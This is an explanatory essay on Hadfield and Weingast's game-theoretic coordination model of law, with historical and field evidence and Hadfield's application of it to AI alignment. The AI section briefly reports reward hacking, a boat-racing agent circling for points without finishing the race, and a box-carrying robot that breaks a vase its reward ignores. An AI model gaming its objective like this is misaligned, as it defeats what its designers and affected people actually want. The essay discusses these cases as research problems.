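# Hadfield and Weingast's coordination model of legal order

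## What counts as law when no state enforces it

The coordination model of legal order is a game-theoretic account of law in which no police or bailiffs enforce the rules. A public institution announces which acts are wrongful, and ordinary people carry out any punishment. Gillian Hadfield, who trained in law and economics, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, published the model in 2012 in *What Is Law? A Coordination Model of the Characteristics of Legal Order*. Legal philosophers had long debated what law is, but economists and political scientists had mostly ignored the question because they took law to be the rules a government makes and enforces.

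Assuming that law is what a well-run state enforces causes practical problems, which *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) traces through several fields. From the early 1990s, aid agencies spent billions of dollars helping poor and formerly communist countries copy Western constitutions and courts, and most of these efforts failed. Under that assumption, the only advice for a badly run country is to become well run first. Other scholars credit law's effect to a taste for fairness or for following rules, but this leaves the taste itself unexplained. Hadfield and Weingast aim to describe what holds legal order together once it exists, and they admit that they cannot yet say how to build it.

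### A definition that leaves out the state

In Hadfield and Weingast's 2012 article, legal order exists when an identifiable institution deliberately classifies some acts as wrongful and people largely avoid those acts as a result. The institution may be a supreme court, a group of village elders or a merchants' guild, and the article's examples include the Archbishop of Hamburg. Any such body is a classification institution, whether or not it can punish anyone.

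Legal order differs from spontaneous order, which is regular behavior that grows out of repeated dealings without anyone announcing the rules. Villagers who gradually came to take turns at a well have a spontaneous order. If the elders declare that nobody may water cattle before noon from next month, and most villagers comply, the village has something closer to law.

Hadfield and Weingast draw on *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart imagined a community with only primary rules, which are customary rules of conduct such as those against theft and violence. Its members have no way to settle doubts about what the rules are, no way to change them except by slow drift, and nobody with authority to decide whether a person has broken one. Secondary rules, which are rules about rules, fill these gaps by setting out how a rule becomes valid, how people may change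 it, and who judges disputes under it. Hart held that law is the union of the two kinds. Hadfield and Weingast keep the capacity for deliberate change, because economists and political scientists are interested in law as a means of pursuing policy. They are less concerned than Hart with the viewpoint of officials who accept the rules as binding, and look from outside at whether people's conduct changes.

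Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because a tyrant who publishes decrees and frightens people into following them meets both conditions. Hadfield and Weingast accept that most such regimes do not deserve to be called legal orders, and they present the two conditions as a minimum. Further features, including generality and openness, narrow the class. These features overlap with the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's list of what makes rules legal.

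Enforcement without officials can come from a person's own conscience or from a cheated trader who retaliates alone. The form that matters most for the model is decentralized collective punishment, a penalty that takes effect only when several ordinary people each decide independently to impose it. Townspeople punish a crooked merchant this way when they each stop buying from him without having agreed to do so. Hiring an enforcement agency doesn't count, because its backers have agreed to act jointly.

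### What game theory had already explained

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which each person's result depends on what the others choose. In a repeated game, the same people face that situation again and again, so what they do today can affect their later results. How much those later results matter today depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that converts next period's money into today's. Suppose a merchant earns 10 in every period of honest trade and could gain an extra 50 once by cheating, after which nobody would ever trade with them again. The lost trade is worth 10δ/(1 − δ) today. If δ is 0.9, the loss is 90, which is more than the 50 gained, so the merchant does better by staying honest. A less patient merchant with a δ of 0.5 would lose only 10, and so would cheat.

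An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each person, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own plan. Some equilibria depend on bluffs. Suppose customers threaten to abandon the only baker in town if the baker sells underweight loaves. The baker may behave, so the threat is never tested. But if the baker did cheat, the customers would probably be back the next morning because they need bread. A threat is credible if people would want to carry it out when the time came. Much of the difficulty in explaining law without a state is showing that threats to punish are credible, since punishers give something up and cannot undo the wrong.

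No penalty is necessary in a coordination game, a special class of game in which each person gains by matching what the other does. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people want to meet in New York but have not agreed on a place. Either Grand Central Station or the Empire State Building will do, provided that both pick the same one. Anything that makes one option stand out (a focal point) is enough to settle the matter.

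The legal scholar Richard McAdams and the economist Roger Myerson built theories of law on this idea. Suppose two people claim the same object, and each wants it but would rather give way than fight. If both expect the current possessor to count as the owner, the possessor stands firm, the rival backs off, and neither has reason to do otherwise. David Hume and, much later, the economist Robert Sugden had explained how such a convention could emerge by itself. McAdams and Myerson added that a legislature or a judge can deliberately choose one.

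Hadfield and Weingast object that payoffs of this sort are probably rare. A seller who can save money by shipping shoddy goods has no wish to match anybody's expectations. Stopping that seller takes a penalty, and the bystanders needed to impose it would usually prefer to stay out of it. The punishers must therefore coordinate, but someone also has to give them a reason to act. McAdams had himself described the focal-point theory as a partial account of law, so the objection is mainly about how much of law the theory leaves out. The economist Kaushik Basu had come closer to Hadfield and Weingast's model by treating law as a focal point for enforcers, but his enforcers were state officials.

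The other gap was in Weingast's own earlier work. In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Weingast published a model of the medieval law merchant, the body of commercial custom that private judges supposedly applied at trade fairs. Traders in the model rarely meet the same partner twice, so a cheat need not fear the victim's revenge. Before each deal, a trader can pay a judge to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment on record. A trader who has done this and is then cheated can complain to the judge, who awards damages but has no power to collect them. The cheat pays anyway, because an unpaid award would spoil all later deals. The model is ingenious, but it works only if everyone agrees on what cheating is. Real buyers and sellers quarrel over whether four days late is late, or whether a cheaper wrapping breaks the bargain. An institution that passes on information is enough only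 when people already agree on such questions. Otherwise somebody has to decide which conduct counts as cheating.

### Athens, and some weaker cases

Hadfield, Weingast and the political scientist Federica Carugati examined one historical case in detail in *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (2015). Athens in the fourth century BC was prosperous, fairly stable and full of lawsuits, but it had few of the institutions that modern states use to enforce law. It had no public prosecutor, professional judges or professional criminal investigators. A board called the Eleven ran the prison and oversaw executions, and city-owned slaves kept order at public meetings.

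Large numbers of citizens took part in classification. The Assembly and, from the end of the fifth century, special boards of lawmakers made the general laws. The city displayed these laws in public, and juries applied them. Juries usually had 201 or 401 citizens for a private suit and 501 or more for a public one. A water clock timed each side's speech, and the jurors then voted by secret ballot without conferring. With hundreds of people voting and more listening, a verdict was close to common knowledge, meaning that people knew it and knew that others knew it too.

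In ancient Athens, more or less everyone was responsible for punishment. A victim who won a private suit had to collect the award himself, seizing goods if the loser would not pay. A loser who resisted faced a second suit and a further debt to the city. Any willing citizen could prosecute a public suit. One common penalty, *atimia*, stripped a man of civic rights such as speaking in the Assembly, but it worked only to the extent that other Athenians noticed him ignoring it and denounced him.

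Some Athenians prosecuted for money, since in certain suits over property owed to the city the successful prosecutor kept a share. Others did it to hurt an enemy, though a fine of 1,000 drachmas for prosecutors who won less than a fifth of the votes discouraged the weakest cases. The motive that matters for the coordination model is that a citizen who helped enforce the law helped maintain a system he might need himself. Demosthenes made a similar argument to a jury in *Against Meidias*, saying that the laws are only writing and cannot run to help a man who cries out, and that their strength lies in the jurors. A speech meant to win a case is weak evidence of what moved the jurors, but Demosthenes evidently expected the argument to sound familiar.

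Athens is a good example of law with little central force, but a more debatable example of clear public classification. The legal historian Adriaan Lanni has argued that Athenian juries judged each dispute in its full context, including the characters of the parties, and gave up a good deal of consistency as a result. If so, an Athenian who knew how past cases were decided could still be unsure how a jury would decide the next one, which is what a potential wrongdoer needs to predict.

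Hadfield and Weingast also cite medieval Iceland, where an annual assembly declared the law and gave judgment but left the winning side to carry it out, and Gold Rush California, where miners wrote their own rules for claims and defended them. Another of their examples, the medieval law merchant, is disputed by historians. Emily Kadens argued in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012) that merchants' customs were local and varied, and that the commercial rules that did spread across Europe came largely through contracts and legislation. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, in a 2012 study of the Champagne fairs, the setting that Milgrom, North and Weingast had used, found that public authorities enforced contracts there, first under the counts of Champagne and later under the French crown. The 2012 model does not depend on this history, since it is a proof that a certain equilibrium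 can exist. But the Champagne fairs are not a test of whether merchants' boycotts would have been enough, because the ruler's officers could compel payment there.

### Evidence from living societies

The Turkana, a pastoral people in Kenya, keep social order informally, without officials to impose it. In 2025 Danson Mwangi, Samir Reynolds, Sarah Mathew and Hadfield published a field study of them in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, whose title states its thesis: *Meta-norms generate stable yet adaptable normative social order in a politically decentralized society*. Meta-norms are norms about norms, such as who may declare an act wrong and who ought to respond, and they closely resemble Hart's secondary rules.

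An earlier conference version by Hadfield, Mathew and Mwangi (2024), *Normative Infrastructure Supports Within-Group Adaptation Among the Turkana*, addresses a gap in a standard theory of cultural evolution, which holds that helpful norms spread because groups that have them outcompete groups that lack them. This competition can only select among norms that some group already has, so it cannot explain how a group changes its own rules quickly. Hadfield and colleagues propose that competition also favored groups with good procedures for classifying and enforcing norms. To find out what procedures the Turkana use, they ran vignette experiments, in which people hear short invented stories and judge what the characters did. The conference version used data from 202 participants.

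Vignettes can show whether people share expectations about who classifies and who punishes, and so how far an informal society resembles legal order. But judging a character in a story requires no sacrifice, and the model's central claim is about people who make sacrifices to punish. Vignette answers also cannot establish that people would stop punishing if the shared classification broke down.

Earlier vignettes from the Turkana suggest a rival explanation. Informal punishment by peers keeps Turkana men taking part in dangerous warfare against other groups, and Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, asked why anyone punishes when others could do it. Her subjects wanted to punish people who shirked their share, and also people who punished irresponsibly. A Turkana man may therefore join in punishing because his neighbors will think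 badly of him if he does not. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model punish only to protect their own future gains. Both motives could operate at once, but evidence that people worry about their neighbors' opinion does not show that they also punish to protect future gains.

Evidence from other societies is mixed on whether third parties punish at all. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* compares two field studies. In 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, third parties often played important roles, chiefly in restoring relationships. In 444 verified transgressions among the Mentawai of Indonesia, the researchers found no evidence that third parties punished offenders, although they often mediated. Demands for punishment came mostly from the victims. A theory that relies on third parties to punish therefore fits the Mentawai poorly, at least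 for everyday wrongs.

### Does law need coercion?

Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, would probably have seen the Mentawai as a warning. In *The Force of Law* (2015), he complained that philosophers since Hart had treated coercion as marginal because they could imagine a legal system without it. He pointed out that some birds cannot fly, but an account of birds that ignored flight would still be poor. Much of what looks like obedience to law is people doing what they would have done anyway, out of self-interest or conscience. Outside those cases, Schauer thought, few people follow a law they dislike merely because it is the law, and sanctions explain most of the remaining compliance.

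In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (also 2015), McAdams argued that sanctions are only one of the ways law changes behavior. A smoking ban can work with almost no official enforcement. Once a no-smoking sign is up, both people expect the non-smoker to win an argument, so the non-smoker complains and the smoker puts the cigarette out.

Hadfield replied to Schauer and McAdams in a 2017 essay, *The Problem of Social Order: What Should We Count as Law?* She objects that both start from the law of modern states and so are left debating how much of its effect comes from force. In her view, law is distinguished by the institution that classifies conduct, and who delivers the penalty is a separate question. This concedes a good deal to Schauer, since the coordination model depends on penalties throughout, though they come from other buyers or neighbors instead of officials. It also adopts McAdams's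 point about shared expectations and applies it to people who lose something by joining in.

This dispute is partly about the definition of "law", and anyone who prefers to reserve the word for what states enforce can do so. The substantive question is whether an announcement alone can get self-interested people to punish a wrong done to somebody else when each would save money by doing nothing.

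## How a public classification makes punishment work

The coordination model is a game between one seller and two buyers, A and B, who deal with each other indefinitely. In each period a buyer can pay a price P in advance for goods worth V. Performing the contract costs the seller c. With probability θ for each buyer in each period, the seller gets a chance to save that cost, perhaps by switching to a slower carrier, in a way that makes the goods worthless to the buyer. The seller keeps the payment whatever happens.

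Suppose V = 100, P = 60, c = 30 and θ = 0.2. A buyer who always received proper goods would gain 40 a period. If the seller took every chance to cut costs, the buyer would still gain 20 on average, because four deliveries in five would be good. Refusing to buy, the only punishment in the game, therefore costs the buyer an average of 20 each time.

Each buyer cares only about their own deals, and the buyers cannot sign a pact or hire an enforcer. The sale is only an example. A and B could equally be serfs, and the seller a lord who might take too much of the harvest.

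### Why private judgments are not enough

A seller who cheats one buyer saves c at once. Each buyer who stays away in the next period costs the seller the profit on one sale, P − c, which is worth δ(P − c) today. If δ is 0.9, one missing customer costs 27, less than the 30 saved, so the victim's boycott alone does not prevent the cheating. Two missing customers cost 54, which is enough to deter it. In general, a boycott by one buyer fails if c is above δP/(1 + δ), and a boycott by both deters the seller if c is below 2δP/(1 + 2δ). The model is about values of c between these limits (28.4 and 38.6 in the example), where the victim needs help from a buyer who has lost nothing.

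Suppose both buyers plan to boycott whenever either of them feels cheated. The threat is not credible, because once the seller has cheated A, both buyers would do better to keep buying. A boycott would not recover A's loss, it would cost each buyer another 20, and when it ended the seller would face the same temptations as before.

In *What is Law?*, a draft of the later article, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) acknowledged that game theory has a standard way to give buyers a reason to punish. Buyers can also punish any buyer who failed to punish, then anyone who failed to punish that buyer, and so on. The 1990 model of the law merchant relied on threats of this kind. Hadfield and Weingast excluded them, partly because they saw no reason outside the equilibrium for anyone to carry them out. That reason looks weaker given Mathew's Turkana vignettes, in which people did want to punish those who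 shirked. Their other reason is stronger. Buyers may disagree about what cheating is, a problem that already limited the 1990 model.

Each buyer in this game uses an idiosyncratic logic (I), a private way of deciding which of the seller's acts wrong them, that others cannot reproduce without unreasonable effort. A manufacturer who has learned to run a factory with almost no stock may find a delivery useless if it comes three days late, while the seller's other customers don't mind the delay. The seller may mistake this buyer's insistence on punctuality for routine nagging. Complaining afterwards does not solve the problem, because a threat of punishment can deter only acts that the seller knows in advance will trigger it.

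### What the institution adds

A classification institution supplies a common logic (R), a public system of reasoning about which performances are wrongful. Nobody can look up R's answer to every future case, so the institution publishes material such as past decisions, incomplete rules and a method of reasoning from them to new situations. The model assumes that everyone who consults this material makes the same prediction about the institution's ruling, and that this is common knowledge. The actual ruling may still differ from that prediction.

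Each period then runs as follows:

1. Each buyer decides whether to buy, and pays.
2. The seller learns whether there is a chance to save the cost, consults the published material, and decides whether to take it.
3. Both buyers see how the seller performed.
4. A buyer who feels wronged says so, and the institution announces whether the performance was wrongful under R.
5. If it was, each buyer decides alone whether to boycott in the next period, whichever of them was the victim.

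The institution rules only on complaints, so it never condemns a delivery that satisfied the buyer. From a buyer's point of view, R can err only by failing to condemn a delivery that the buyer found unsatisfactory. A real customer might threaten a false complaint to get a discount, but the game leaves out that kind of bargaining.

The value of R to a buyer depends on the buyer's estimate of convergence (r), the share of acts wrongful by the buyer's own logic that R also classifies as wrongful. If the seller expects both buyers to boycott after any act that is wrongful under R, the buyer suffers only the wrongs that R misses. In the example, the buyer's average gain per period rises from 20 to 20 + 20r.

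Now suppose the seller has wronged B, and A must decide whether to join the boycott. Joining costs A 20. If it secures deterrence from then on, A gains 20r in every later period, which is worth 20r × δ/(1 − δ) today. With general values in place of the numbers, a buyer who is sure of the other's support joins if

r ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × ((1 − θ)V − P)/(θV).

The last fraction is the cost of one boycott divided by the average loss per period from the seller's wrongs. In the example both are 20, so the minimum r depends only on the buyer's patience, δ. If δ is 0.9, r need only reach 0.11, and a self-interested buyer will support an institution that overlooks eight of every nine grievances that buyer has. If δ is 0.6, r must reach 0.67.

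### Why a buyer carries out the threat

All this assumes that boycotting now preserves future deterrence. It might, because r is private. Only A knows how well R serves A, and A revises the estimate as the institution publishes more rulings, so B and the seller can't be sure that A still finds R worth supporting.

Suppose the seller mistakenly delivers something wrongful under R. If A boycotts, the others learn that R still serves A well enough, but if A keeps buying, they conclude that it does not. B then has no reason to boycott in future, since one buyer cannot deter the seller alone, and the seller goes back to cutting costs whenever possible. To prevent that, A boycotts and gives up 20, even when the victim was B.

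The proof shows that these plans and beliefs are consistent with each other. A buyer gains by boycotting exactly when r is high enough, so the others are right to infer from a missed boycott that r has fallen. Given that inference, the threat to boycott is credible, and the plans and beliefs form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The private estimate gives the players a reason for their beliefs, but their incentive to punish is that they expect one missed boycott to end deterrence. If the others would overlook a single absence, A could skip the boycott and save the 20.

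Buyer A is less willing to join if A doubts that buyer B will, because A may give up a purchase when B does not. If A puts the probability of this at ρ, the required r rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). Doubt also reduces the penalty the seller expects.

| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's saving from cheating once | 30 | 30 |
| Seller's loss if one buyer boycotts | 27 | 18 |
| Seller's loss if both boycott | 54 | 36 |
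| Lowest r for a buyer sure of the other | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Lowest r if the other may stay out (ρ = 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.74 |

With δ at 0.6, the arrangement works only if there is little doubt. Once ρ passes one third, even a perfect R would not persuade a buyer to boycott. The seller is no longer deterred once ρ passes one sixth, because the expected loss of 36 then falls below 30, according to the formula in the appendix to Hadfield and Weingast's draft.

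### Which features of law follow

Lon Fuller held that legal rules must be general, published, prospective, clear, consistent, stable, possible to obey, and applied as announced. Hadfield and Weingast arrive at all of these requirements except that rules be possible to obey, and they add some requirements of their own. They reason from what a buyer would need to know before giving up a purchase, without appealing to fairness. Their proof supports some of these requirements much better than others.

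Universality is the closest to a proved result. Every buyer whose boycott is necessary must have an r above the threshold, so R has to address the circumstances of both A and B. This requirement is much weaker than equal treatment. With δ at 0.9 and little doubt, both buyers would still participate if an institution upheld 95% of A's grievances and 15% of B's. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that evenhanded rules are more likely to succeed, because an institution that doesn't know its users' private needs has a better chance of satisfying them with general rules.

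R can also leave people out. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a third buyer, C, a peasant, while A and B belong to the elite. If a boycott by A and B is still enough to deter the seller, R may treat a performance as wrongful only when the victim is one of the elite. C gains protection only if C's help becomes necessary, for example because the seller can sell to only two of the three next period and nobody knows which two. In their later account, Hadfield and Weingast wrote that universality requires an end to systems of privilege, and put the qualification in a footnote. The peasant case deserves more prominence, because in the model people get protection in return for their power to punish, and those with the least power often most need protecting.

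The argument for generality and stability is informal and rests on how buyers could estimate r. A buyer has to predict rulings on situations that may not have arisen yet and that perhaps only that buyer can foresee. A rule that deliveries more than four days late are wrongful would help, as would a body of decisions from which a reader could work out the answer to a new case. A bare list of past outcomes would not help much. The published material must also govern future conduct, and later rulings must follow from it.

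Legal philosophers usually want rules to be stable so that people can obey them. The seller in the game needs stability only for that reason, and could cope with new rules every period if the institution announced them in time. The buyers need the rules to stay the same for longer, because they lose by boycotting now and benefit later. With δ at 0.9 and r at 0.5, a buyer needs three periods of protection to make up for the loss from one boycott.

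Clarity is different because the game assumes that everybody reads R the same way. The proof therefore shows that clear and consistent classification is enough for legal order, but not whether it is necessary. Hadfield and Weingast argue that real communities will need an "authoritative steward," a recognized person or body that makes the final decision in doubtful cases, such as a supreme court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland.

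The arguments for impersonality and openness go further beyond the proof. Reasoning is impersonal if it gives the same answer whoever applies it. With only two buyers, an oracle that answered questions by its own private logic might be enough. A large market would soon overwhelm it with questions, and traders might not want to reveal their plans in order to ask. Hadfield and Weingast infer that the institution must also be neutral, which is one reason A cannot simply offer A's own judgment as the common logic. Openness means that people can bring their own evidence and arguments to the institution. The manufacturer with no stock is more likely to support R if it will have a chance to explain why three days matter, though Hadfield and Weingast present this as a conjecture.

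### Limits of the proof

The result is an existence proof, so it does not rule out other outcomes. The same game also has an equilibrium in which nobody boycotts and the seller cheats at every opportunity, and the proof gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other. *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017) makes this criticism of game theories of law in general, arguing that they cannot predict the size or shape of the cooperation that emerges.

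The model also takes R as given. Hadfield and Weingast compare life under R only with having no deterrence, not with rival institutions, which is why such a poor R can survive in the example. They suggest elsewhere that competition among institutions, as in medieval Europe, might favor better ones, but they have not modeled this.

The 2011 draft includes a first step toward explaining how legal order begins. A boycotts alone for one period and announces R as the reason, then boycotts for a second period, in which B may join. A therefore bears the loss from boycotting twice and waits longer for any benefit. In the example with δ at 0.9, A needs an r of at least 0.23 if B is certain to join, and 0.47 if B has an even chance of joining. With δ at 0.6, A would not start even if R matched A's own logic perfectly, although buyers that impatient could sustain a legal order that already existed.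 The published model omits this opening stage and begins with R in place.

Free riding is a more serious difficulty, since the game avoids it by making every buyer's boycott necessary. In a town with a thousand customers, each could leave the boycott to the others. Hadfield and Weingast reply that skipping the boycott would still hurt a customer, because others would take it as a sign that support for R was weakening. They expect the equilibrium to survive where only a few people can punish any given wrong, so that each person's choice affects what the others believe. They have not proved this, and their reply is weak for the town of a thousand, where hardly anyone would notice one more customer in the shop. They accept that free riding may be a major reason states took over enforcement.

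Ambiguity undermines the signal on which the arrangement depends. If A and B can honestly disagree about how to read R, a missed boycott may mean that A has given up on R, or only that A read it differently. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that buyers might wait for several missed boycotts before drawing a conclusion, but they have not shown that this would work, and they suspect that the tolerance for ambiguity is low. Their later account explains that the tolerance is low because players' predictions of a ruling must be common knowledge as well as correct. If Athenian juries were as hard to predict as Lanni's account implies, Athens managed with more ambiguity than the model can yet explain.

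A seller's confusion about R causes less trouble. If the seller misreads R and commits a wrong that both buyers recognize, the buyers still boycott. Each buyer can account for the risk of such mistakes by using a somewhat lower r.

### Can a state enforce law alone?

At the end of the draft, Hadfield and Weingast wondered whether a shift to central enforcement leads away from the rule of law. An institution that relies on volunteers has to keep r high enough for each one it needs, but a ruler with a sufficiently powerful police force does not. Hadfield and Weingast also doubted that a state could enforce the law entirely alone, since it would need more enforcers to watch its enforcers, or very harsh penalties to make up for catching few offenders.

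Hadfield and Weingast developed this suspicion into an argument in *Is Rule of Law an Equilibrium Without Private Ordering?*, circulated in 2016. Private ordering here means any enforcement by people who are not officials, including criticizing or excluding an offender, using force where the law permits it, and helping the police. Ordinary modern states have plenty of it, so the argument concerns regimes that could function without it. Such a regime may still be lawful, but this would depend on "the peculiar, historical and contingent facts of individual identity or the balance of power," according to a passage that the legal scholar Lisa Austin quotes in her Jotwell review.

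Austin adds an example of how a lawful state might lose the check that private enforcement provides. Police who can get records from phone companies and social networks have less need for witnesses to come forward, so people who think a law is unjust have fewer chances to withhold their help.

Hadfield and Weingast say in their abstract that a regime with purely central enforcement will not reliably achieve legal order. A stronger version, in a passage quoted by Econlib, is that without the discipline of private enforcers a government "cannot succeed in sustaining law." The 2012 model supports neither version directly, because it gives one reason why an institution might adopt the features of law, and a regime that lacks this reason may have others. Even a dictator who wants obedience needs rules that subjects can find and understand before they act, so publicity, clarity and prospectivity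 could survive under purely central enforcement. The features most at risk are those that mattered mainly to the buyers, such as stability over many years and a hearing for unusual grievances.

Other work gives the state a more constructive role. In Aldashev and Zanarone's model in *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions* (2012), strong individuals who hold the power to punish can also use it to seize one another's property. Concentrating that power in a ruler prevents such seizures and allows milder punishments to uphold the law. Chen and Deakin argue in *On Heaven's Lathe* (2015) that respect for a state's legal authority requires impersonal markets and a capable state to develop together, and does not form from private conduct alone. Both accounts are compatible with the weaker claim, since a state can be necessary for law in a large society and still need its citizens' help to remain lawful.

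## Why Hadfield says AI must learn from institutions

Hadfield's argument about AI begins with long-term contracts, the subject of her doctoral thesis. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act as the people affected by it would want. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) treat this as a version of the old economic problem of getting one person to act in another's interest when no contract can cover everything. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, coauthored much of the work that follows with her.

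### Objectives as incomplete contracts

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. OpenAI once rewarded such a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. It learned to spin in circles, hitting the targets that gave points, and never finished the race.

An economist would call the reward function an incomplete contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas, for example, doesn't provide for a hurricane that destroys the crop. No contract covers every circumstance, because people can't foresee them all, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the relevant facts. Reward designers face much the same limits, and no known learning method can handle some of their goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and mostly unavoidable,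 even when engineers are careful.

Adding rewards can make results worse. Economists have shown that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them for test scores, since teachers paid for scores neglect whatever the tests don't measure. Similarly, a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may stop making room for other drivers, which is much harder to measure than speed.

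Hadfield's favorite example comes from a 2016 paper on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later leaves a vase of water in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on moving boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases either. The worker expects that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing the job or looking foolish, and might also feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unstated obligations implied terms, and the worker finds them by predicting what other people would punish.

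A general instruction to avoid breaking things would not be a substitute. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase. But if the patients also believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will hinder their recovery, the worker should go around it after all.

Community norms have gaps too, so the worker must sometimes predict how a court or a boss would settle a doubtful case. The seller in the coordination model does this when consulting the common logic (R). Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system needs the same ability to predict what a community and its institutions will condemn, whatever the rules are.

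The analogy is weakest on motive. The worker avoids the vase because the penalty would hurt, but a robot has no wages to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers build in a loss, roughly equivalent to guilt, whenever the system predicts that a community would judge its action wrongful. Compliance then depends on the designer, whereas in the 2012 model it follows from the seller's own interest. The vase example is also dated. The robot was given only a reward, while a current language model has been trained on enough text to predict that people mind broken vases, so the argument now rests on cases that general knowledge doesn't settle.

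### Normative competence

Hadfield has in mind an ability called normative competence. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), which she wrote with Hadfield-Menell and Rakshit Trivedi and the Knight First Amendment Institute published, defines it as a system's ability to notice when others penalize it, work out which of its acts caused the penalty, and change its behavior accordingly. In one example, an AI agent picks suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election. Another supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and wants its money before it delivers again. The agent has to work out how the community would classify each possible response, and whether anyone would act on that classification.

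The formal version starts with an agent that doesn't know which acts a community punishes or how its members respond to violations. The agent holds beliefs about both and revises them as it sees what happens. It is competent to within a margin ε if, across a range of communities, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew the rules from the start. The margin cannot shrink to zero if the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be punished.

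An agent that predicts punishment well can also predict when a violation will go unpunished. The Knight Institute paper therefore measures compliance separately from predictive skill, using sanction regret, which counts the punishable acts an agent commits beyond those expected in equilibrium. Acts count whether or not anybody notices them, and later acts count for less.

Hadfield and her coauthors also want AI agents to help punish violations, for instance by refusing to deal with a firm that flouts the law. In the boycott model, neither of the two buyers can deter the seller alone, so if one hands its purchasing to software that never boycotts, the seller has no reason to stay honest.

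### Preferences, constitutions and changing norms

Developers have two common ways of giving a model values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. In constitutional AI, the model criticizes and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. In *Alignment is social*, a talk at the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Hadfield (2025) objected that both methods treat values as things to copy from people's heads or from documents. She thinks that a group's institutions and habits of punishment continually produce its values, and that copying them once is unsafe.

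The best case for preference training is that it already captures more than preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the people who compare answers usually apply standards that suit the model's role, such as harmlessness, rather than report what they would like as users. The training therefore aligns the model with norms for an assistant. This is a good answer to the complaint that RLHF only adds up individual tastes, but it helps less with the customs of a particular hospital or trading floor, which those people may never have seen.

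Hadfield objects that constitutions need courts, because phrases such as "due process" are vague enough to last for centuries and somebody has to decide what they require in a given case. *Altared Environments*, a draft from her Altar project circulating by December 2024, adds that AI developers lack the legitimacy to choose everyone's norms.

Anthropic addresses part of this criticism in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models. In a passage that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes, the company acknowledges that rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and says judgment can "adapt to novel situations." The criticism therefore applies less to a model trained for judgment than to one with a fixed list of rules. But under the coordination model, even good private judgment is an idiosyncratic logic (I) if other people cannot predict its conclusions, and publishing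 the principles behind it only partly solves that problem.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also argues that an AI system can serve one organization perfectly and still do harm, but offers a competing remedy: aligning AI and institutions together. Its approach would record people's values in a richer and more structured form than preferences or plain text, whereas Hadfield would have the system keep learning them from what institutions decide and what people punish.

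A listener at the FAR.AI talk asked why RLHF couldn't extract the model of shared norms that each person already carries. Hadfield agreed that people have such a model and that an AI system would need one too, but she replied that the norms keep changing, so a system that stored them and then stopped learning would soon be wrong. Her example was mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives independent support, noting that researchers have trained artificial agents on children's stories, and that stories only ten years old may carry parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion.

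The reply shows that an AI system needs current information, but not that developers must abandon preference or constitution training. A developer could retrain more often, or the model could look up the rules before acting. Either would work for a new mask order, but much less well for the point when people stopped glaring at people without masks, which no institution announced. Hadfield's case is strongest for unannounced changes like this, where the only evidence is how people treat each other.

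### Experiments before 2025

Hadfield and her coauthors first tested these ideas on simple simulated agents. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) studied silly rules, which are enforced rules whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as dress codes and greeting rituals. The simulation, published in 2019, compared groups with and without silly rules after a shock to members' confidence that the group could still enforce its important rules. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports that groups with silly rules were better at keeping their members, provided that the rules were not too burdensome to follow.

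This happens because silly rules supply information. Suppose a rule about sharing meat comes up once a week and a rule about hairstyles comes up every day. Members who watch both get eight chances a week, instead of one, to see whether their neighbors still punish violations. This is relevant to the 2012 model, in which everyone learns from a missed boycott that support for the rules is failing. The simulation takes the rules as given, includes no institution to announce them, and doesn't explain why anybody punishes violations.

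The 2020 paper was the preprint of a study that Raphael Köster, Hadfield and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2022. Their agents learned by reinforcement in a world with several kinds of berry, one poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so agents had trouble linking the harm to the berry. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished any that did. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's returns further because it gave agents more practice at enforcement. Agents learned to enforce the taboos first, then to comply once others were enforcing them.

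That order fits Hadfield and Weingast's view that punishment is what needs explaining and that compliance follows from it. But the study does not test their explanation of punishment, because the agents could not see any rule and the environment rewarded them for punishing the right targets.

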